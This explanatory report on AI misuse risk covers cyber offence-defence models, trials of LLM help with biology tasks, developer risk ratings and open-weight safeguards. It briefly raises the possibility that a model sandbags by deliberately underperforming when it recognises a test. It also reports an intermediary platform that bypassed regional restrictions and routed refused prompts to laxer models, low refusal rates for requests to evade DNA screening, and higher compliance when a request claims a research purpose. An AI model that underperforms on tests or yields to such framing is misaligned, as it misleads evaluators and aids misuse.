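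In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the same cost trend to argue against trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Governments can monitor the most advanced models because few organisations can afford to train them. But the ability to help a novice hack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to worry about anyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

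Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Society can use that time to prepare. Her suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

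She also describes how the buffer could fail. It could be too short, or the owners of critical systems could find the work too difficult. Somebody could also discover a technique, even under a freeze, that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her worst case, in which several new threats arrive within a few years, would be much less likely under a freeze. But each existing capability gets only one buffer, and some of these buffers have already started. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had begun with systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research, from early 2025.

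*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while holding fixed both the capability and how widely it has spread. It divides adaptation measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements that make it easier to catch and prosecute the attackers. Defence could mean finding and fixing flaws in the grid's software, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid.

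Bernardi and colleagues' precedents are encouraging but limited. In Britain, pedestrian collisions and the number of smokers both rose and later fell, partly because governments acted. However, the response to smoking took decades after its dangers were widely known. Both harms also consisted of many separate deaths, so people could count the deaths, try a remedy and count again. They warn that adaptation is much harder when even temporary unchecked harm does permanent damage.

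### Software: one fix, many machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That makes defence look quicker than it is, because someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers would rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders found, so searching for them did little good. But in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he says that attackers with AI tools similar to the defenders' will probably find the same flaws and exploit them before patches are in place. Software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who search with language models. This overlap favours the defender in the zero-day model, but in practice it protects only the people who install the fix in time.

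Rescorla's main opponent on this point is Holley of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Holley argues that defects are finite and that AI tools will eventually let developers remove them. Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026-level model, found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Rescorla replies that Mozilla had early access to Mythos, which most developers did not, and he expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term. A freeze in capability would strengthen Holley's case, because a model that never improves can find only so many flaws in a given program. Once developers have fixed those, attackers with the same model have to build better tools around it or wait for new code.

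Several 2026 models include the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when it is discovered and leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. The paper shows that if AI speeds up attack and defence equally, the rate of successful exploits can still rise. If attackers win the same share of races against defenders, they succeed more often when there are more races in a year. The paper also finds that patching times are heavy-tailed, so a few flaws stay open for a very long time and keep the overall exposure high.

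*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a setting in which the number of attackers targeting an unpatched flaw can grow. The expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. A company that is excellent at finding flaws but slow to fix them therefore gets little protection.

Attackers can also give up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker stops searching once

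m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate of repair, v is what access is worth to the attacker over time, r is how quickly a unit of the attacker's effort finds a flaw, and c is what that unit costs. If cheaper AI cuts c to a tenth, the defender's m × μ must be ten times as large to have the same effect. Below the threshold, better defence can make attackers try harder. With repair speed fixed, the paper's formulas imply that their effort peaks when m × μ is a quarter of the threshold, though by then their chance of success has already dropped to a half.

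Lohn is cautiously optimistic about defence, provided that defenders keep pace with discovery. They can lock accounts after failed logins, slow suspicious connections and require a person to approve the deletion of important files. They can also add layers of security. If an attack has to get past n independent layers and has probability q of passing each, it succeeds with probability q^n. When q is 10%, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in the relative speed of detection and attack has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

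Many organisations do not do these things. Installing a patch can mean shutting down a system, and a bad patch can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Flaws in hardware are harder to fix, and some old industrial equipment may never get an update at all. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the favourable long-run result assumes that companies invest in defence. A company that spends nothing on defence is at a disadvantage against an attacker who invests in attacks.

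Researchers disagree about which targets are most exposed. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says AI has traditionally helped defenders but may now favour attackers, partly because the most capable models are increasingly expensive to run. That reason would weaken if capability stayed fixed, because existing performance would get cheaper. An essay in the national security publication Lawfare argues that AI changes least when states attack large, well-funded organisations, whose networks produce more data for defensive AI to use. If so, small organisations are in greater danger. The failure of one poorly defended water company or hospital would be serious, but a catastrophe would usually require many of them to fail together.

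### Bodies: no update to install

A developer can write a software patch once and copy it for almost nothing. Protecting people against a new disease means designing a vaccine or drug, testing it, manufacturing a dose for each person and persuading people to take it. An epidemic may spread faster than people can complete these steps.

Defenders may not gain much from having the better AI model. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction program may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

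Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions, vaccines look like a poor way to cover every point of attack, because there are too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases without being tailored to the pathogen. They don't need to be perfect, since an outbreak shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would infect three others, masks halve transmission, and cleaner air cuts the remainder by 40%. Each case then causes an average of 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. But somebody has to buy the masks and install the ventilation beforehand, and people have to use them.

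Defenders can also act before an outbreak. Rescorla thinks defences against AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons will have to be largely physical, because nobody can keep safeguards on open-weight models. He recommends restricting dangerous materials, watching for attempts to buy them and screening synthesis requests. These measures would work equally well against someone who learned the techniques from a textbook.

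### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the yearly number of successful attacks could rise and then fall without any change in the models. Attempts start at 1,000 a year, double every year for three years as access spreads, and then stay at 8,000. Defenders at first fail to stop 10% of attempts, and that share halves every 18 months.

| Year | Attempts | Share not stopped | Successes | Successes if defence never improves |
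|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 6.3% | 126 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4.0% | 159 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 | 800 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1.6% | 126 | 800 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 1.0% | 79 | 800 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 0.6% | 50 | 800 |

Successes rise for three years because attempts double faster than the unstopped share halves. They peak when attempts stop growing, then fall, and keep falling after year 6. If the unstopped share halved in less than a year, successes would fall from the start. If attempts kept doubling every year, successes would keep rising by about 26% a year despite improving defences.

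The difference is larger when added up over time. If the decline continued forever, there would be about 925 successes in total, nearly two thirds of them in the first four years. Suppose one success in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 9%. If defence never improves, the chance is nearly 8% every year once attempts have levelled off. Better defence would therefore limit the total risk instead of letting it accumulate indefinitely, but most of that risk would come early.

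### Where the example could go wrong

The example assumes that attackers never get better at using the models. Even under a freeze, they would probably share methods and build better software. If that learning alone would double the unstopped share every three years, the share would, on net, halve every three years instead of every 18 months. Successes would then peak at 400 and still number 200 in year 6. On the other hand, the people whom cheap tools attract may be less skilled than existing attackers, which would lower the share of attacks that succeed.

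Equal access for defenders is also doubtful. Suppose one target in ten never improves its defences, and attackers choose targets at random. Successful attacks peak at 260 a year, are still at 125 in year 6 and never fall below 80. Attackers who can recognise the weak targets would succeed more often. Safeguards can make access less equal. Rescorla doubts that developers can reliably tell legitimate security research from an attack, so a cautious company may refuse to help a defender while the attacker uses an open-weight model.

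The example's most serious weakness is that it counts every success equally and lets the process continue afterwards. This is reasonable for ransomware, where companies suffer hundreds of attacks and learn from them. But there might be only a handful of attempts to cause an engineered pandemic in a decade, and the first success could kill millions. If that happened in year 2, a low success rate in year 6 would come too late to prevent it. Defenders would also get little practice from so few attempts, so they would have to improve by planning for and spending on a danger they had never seen.

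### What data would settle it

To distinguish these curves, researchers would need to count attempted and successful attacks separately, because attempts can rise while defences improve. They would also need to use the same definitions each year and count severe cases separately. Records of cyberattacks provide some of this data, but many failed attempts go unnoticed.

For software, data on patching would be more informative. The useful measures are how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after learning of it, and how long it takes for 50%, 90% and 99% of affected machines to get the fix. If the first half of users patch faster every year but the last 1% never patch, critical systems in that last group remain exposed.

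Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest measuring how often different automated tools find the same flaws, which gives a rough estimate of how many remain. If one tool finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common, the total is about 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. Together the tools have found 140, which leaves about 60. The estimate is too low if the tools are similar and miss the same flaws.

A more direct test would keep one model and its tools unchanged and run them every year, with permission, against software that people use. If they broke into fewer systems each year, defences would be improving relative to that level of capability. A second team could use the same model but improve its tools, to measure how much attackers were learning.

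There is no comparable series of biological attacks to count, so researchers would have to track the defences instead: the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, the days needed to detect an outbreak, the months from identifying a pathogen to mass vaccination, and the number of essential workers that stockpiled masks could protect until then.

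## Controlled trials of AI help with biological work

An engineered pathogen is one of the few weapons with which a small group might kill millions, so it matters whether existing models make one easier to produce. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a language model and the internet, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do on biological tasks.

An attacker must want to cause mass harm, settle on a plan, obtain materials and a place to work, produce a pathogen or toxin, and release it so that it reaches many people. A pathogen must then keep spreading despite quarantine and treatment. If these stages were independent, the chance of a successful attack would be the product of the chances of passing each one, and a model that doubled the chance at one stage would double the total. But help adds little at a stage the attacker could manage anyway,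 and it can't make the attack succeed if there is another stage he can't pass.

The trials cover only planning and production. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that release gets much less attention. The way a weapon is released can determine how many people die. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and might have killed hundreds if it had released the gas as first planned.

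Trials can't measure intent either, and biological attacks may be rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. David Manheim, another researcher whom Transformer interviewed, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. According to the article, those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. AI could be dangerous if it gives that expertise to people who already have the motive.

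### Early tests of written plans

Two trials from January 2024 tested only planning. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people work in small teams on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The plans were slightly worse with one model and slightly better with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used the public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

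OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the experts gained more than the students, the opposite of what people who worry mainly about amateurs would expect.

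Both studies are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old. A written plan is also weak evidence of what a person could carry out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Language models overtook specialists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it remained unclear whether beginners could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it (METR 2026).

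The largest trial of that question is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 in the last weeks. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

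The participants had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The organisers stated the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial tested only part of the production process. The organisers supplied the laboratory and an inventory of materials to choose from, so participants did not have to find a workspace or obtain materials from a supplier who might be suspicious. Some of the tasks were simplified, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

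Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on the individual tasks, with a higher success rate in four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, these rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, although excluding those who left early can bias a comparison. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

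Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

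### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, so the main comparison is very imprecise. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group, with 7.8% (six of 77) against 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

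The trial was also likely to miss a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the internet group had so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The study can rule out a dramatic effect. When planning it, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. At 40.4%, about 31 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

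The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% chance of being above 1. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes a very large effect on beginners look unlikely for mid-2025 models. Both intervals exclude the fivefold uplift that forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* linked to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak.

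A factor of 1.4 would be a small change in the chance that one attempt succeeds, but AI could also affect how many people try. More people in the AI group got started on the tasks, and models may similarly encourage some would-be attackers who would otherwise give up at the first technical paper. A trial that pays people to attend can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

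*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, uses the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check whether, as many readers concluded from the result, practical skill was the obstacle and no chatbot could supply it. The analysis concentrates on the DNA assembly task, which begins with the purely intellectual step of choosing the right pieces and method.

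In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had failed at the bench. But many had ordered several pieces, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different breakdown:

| AI group, DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
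| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of those with a workable plan, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded under the original coding and 12 of 29 (41%) under the new one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to wrong advice from the models as well as lack of skill. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

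If all 60 had chosen the right pieces and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, better advice alone could plausibly have added many successes on this task. The breakdown covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether people with the internet alone chose better or worse.

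Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based only on checking the models' advice. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory uplift trial in which beginners used 2026-level models.

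### Much larger effects on a computer

Beginners gain far more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The average score was about 3.5 times higher with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

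One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing on five statements would be right about 3% of the time, which helps explain the low scores. Experts average about 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except AI or colleagues. Beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which is above the experts' average.

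On most of the sets, the best model working alone did better than beginners who used models. Participants sometimes distrusted a correct answer or failed to get one from the model. AI gave no advantage on only one set, a long virology problem on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, so nobody had to find it. If that explains the result, much of AI's help on the other sets may have been finding and sorting information.

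The study had few participants for the range of tasks it covered. Ten people answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 others with technical backgrounds did the programming problems. Participants knew whether they had AI, and those without it may have tried less hard, since their pay didn't depend on their scores. But effort alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

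AI multiplied beginners' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test more than fivefold, while models of the same generation raised beginners' success on a laboratory task about 1.4 times. A model's high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that it can make a beginner competent in the laboratory. A low score would be more informative, since a model that can't answer the questions can't help a beginner much.

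### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people find hard to write down, such as the feel of a delicate procedure or the sense that something has gone wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the standard statement of the view that the need for such knowledge protects us from bioweapons. She argues that even state weapons programmes struggled because the relevant expertise is held by experienced teams and doesn't transfer well through documents. If she is right, much of what an attacker would need is missing from the documents used to train AI models.

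In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest paths to misuse don't require it.

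They add that basic laboratory skill is common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

The laboratory trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture within eight weeks, although it was supposed to be the task for which beginners most needed a teacher beside them. Nearly everyone failed the harder tasks, but the reanalysis traces many of those failures to an intellectual mistake, which a better model could correct. However, 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still failed. Students in the trial could also try as often as they liked, in a good laboratory, without hiding what they were doing.

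Jia and colleagues are most persuasive about the basic skills, which large numbers of people plainly do learn. Their claim that simple paths require only these skills is harder to check, because publishing the detailed evidence would mean publishing a guide. The claim also has to fit the small number of successful attacks in the historical record. If basic skills were enough, many thousands of people could already have attempted an attack, so that small number would have to reflect a lack of intent. AI's help with technique would then change less than it first appears to, since most of the people who could use it don't want to carry out an attack.

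The more worrying possibility is that existing models supply judgment. In arguing for testing its models for biological risks, Anthropic suggests that a sufficiently advanced model could provide otherwise tacit knowledge and help when the work goes wrong partway through, which a website can't do. Troubleshooting takes people years to learn, and the Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure this skill.

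### Evidence on 2026-level models

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the expert average and three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Scores on some other biology tests fell, and SecureBio saw no large jump in capability. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

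The quality of the model's judgment is less clear. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested agents by giving them real laboratory records up to some decision and having them choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. They often showed that they had the necessary knowledge after a one-sentence hint, which an expert could give but a beginner usually couldn't. The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once. The criteria also follow what one laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks.

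OpenAI ran further tests for its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model. Turner quotes the biological findings in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In one exploratory test, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it had to invent methods for computational biology. A third simulated several weeks of work on harmless organisms in an advanced laboratory, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI has not decided what score on the simulation would be alarming.

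Two specialists in pandemic science also tried to get a version of the model without safeguards to suggest new biological threats. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of what a specialist could get from the model over weeks of work.

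Specialists seem to plan better with AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 participants, in which biologists with doctorates drew up plans for causing a biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, significantly higher than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic ran the trial itself, and it tested only planning, but it found a clear effect where the trials of January 2024 had found none.

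OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory signs that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to the five targets OpenAI had chosen, though specialised programs helped supply sequences and pick candidates. The study didn't compare scientists with and without the model, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does suggest that a trained biologist can now use a general chatbot for some of the design work that used to require separate, awkward software.

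### How developers rate the risk

Developers have to decide how dangerous a model is before anyone can run a long trial. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In 2026 it gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are also rated High.

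These ratings determine which safeguards a model gets, but they are poor evidence of how many people it could help. Rating a model High too early loses a company some convenience, but waiting for proof could mean the safeguards come too late. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts it deserves the Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

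Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safety level in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was the company's own trials, in which AI noticeably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Such trials were very small, often with eight to ten participants.

The company's concern has since widened to skilled users. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It said it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. This admission of uncertainty doesn't show that the new models have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic made it despite having a commercial interest in being able to give the assurance.

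Safeguards greatly affect what people can get from these models, but they can fail. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then changed the model, and the new version refused all of them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of the participants who had AI showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

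### Attempts in the real world

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarises them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that none was an attack and that Anthropic was unsure what the researchers intended.

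In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The project aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic linked this application to a military research institute, while describing the researchers as civilians. The request came through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed any prompt Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities.

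In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked him from using the most capable models, so he used weaker ones, mainly for data analysis and study design. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgment is believable because the work was at an early planning stage and the models were weaker.

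A third case involved a grant application from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory with access to live viruses and high-containment facilities. The people in these three cases already had training, colleagues or equipment, which the beginners in the laboratory trial lacked. They would need less basic instruction and be better able to notice when a model's advice was wrong. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people like them.

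## Tests of open-weight models and their safeguards

Anthropic could filter those researchers' requests and ban their accounts because its models ran on its own servers. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it, because the prompts never reach the developer and there is no account to ban. Microsoft and NVIDIA make this point in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026): safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

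Companies that host open models for paying customers can still filter and monitor their use, and many people will use such a host because the largest models need expensive chips. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring can look for a laxer host, or rent chips and run the model without one.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it or tighten the filters. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using and sharing it. Before release, the developer therefore has to consider everything people might later learn to do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet. Rescorla argues that new laws restricting open models would hardly affect criminals, since capable models are already widely available.

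### How far open models lag behind

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its capabilities index. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

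*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with that of closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it came out. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

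| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open models from January to September | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's two estimates suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, casts doubt on whether the gap is still narrowing, though Epoch used different tests.

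Published test scores can also overstate what open models can do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked this claim in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using a private programming test that the model could not have seen in training. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. It scored 21% on a test of building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

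Open models are cheaper, however. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts won't help with a step the model can't do at all.

### What a freeze would do to the gap

Even if nobody ever built a better model than the best ones of November 2026, open models would reach that level of hacking ability between about March and June 2027, provided open developers stayed four to seven months behind. Abilities that closed developers now keep behind filters would then be available to anyone with the hardware, and defenders would lose their head start.

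This forecast could easily be wrong. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open models may also be catching up partly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a better one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that American companies want to cooperate against Chinese distillation of their models. If they succeeded, open models would take longer to catch up.

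Developers might also stop publishing their best weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an online service, although both companies have released many open models. The Manhattan Institute points out that the leading American companies don't publish even their older models. If every developer did the same, the gap could last indefinitely, unless somebody stole or leaked the weights.

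Even if nobody released another model, people could improve the ones already released. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of a finished base model. Other groups with enough money and skill could do similar work on weights they have downloaded.

### Whether models agree to help

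Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorist activities. Each request was a single message with no follow-up. Some stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. When the testers changed only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

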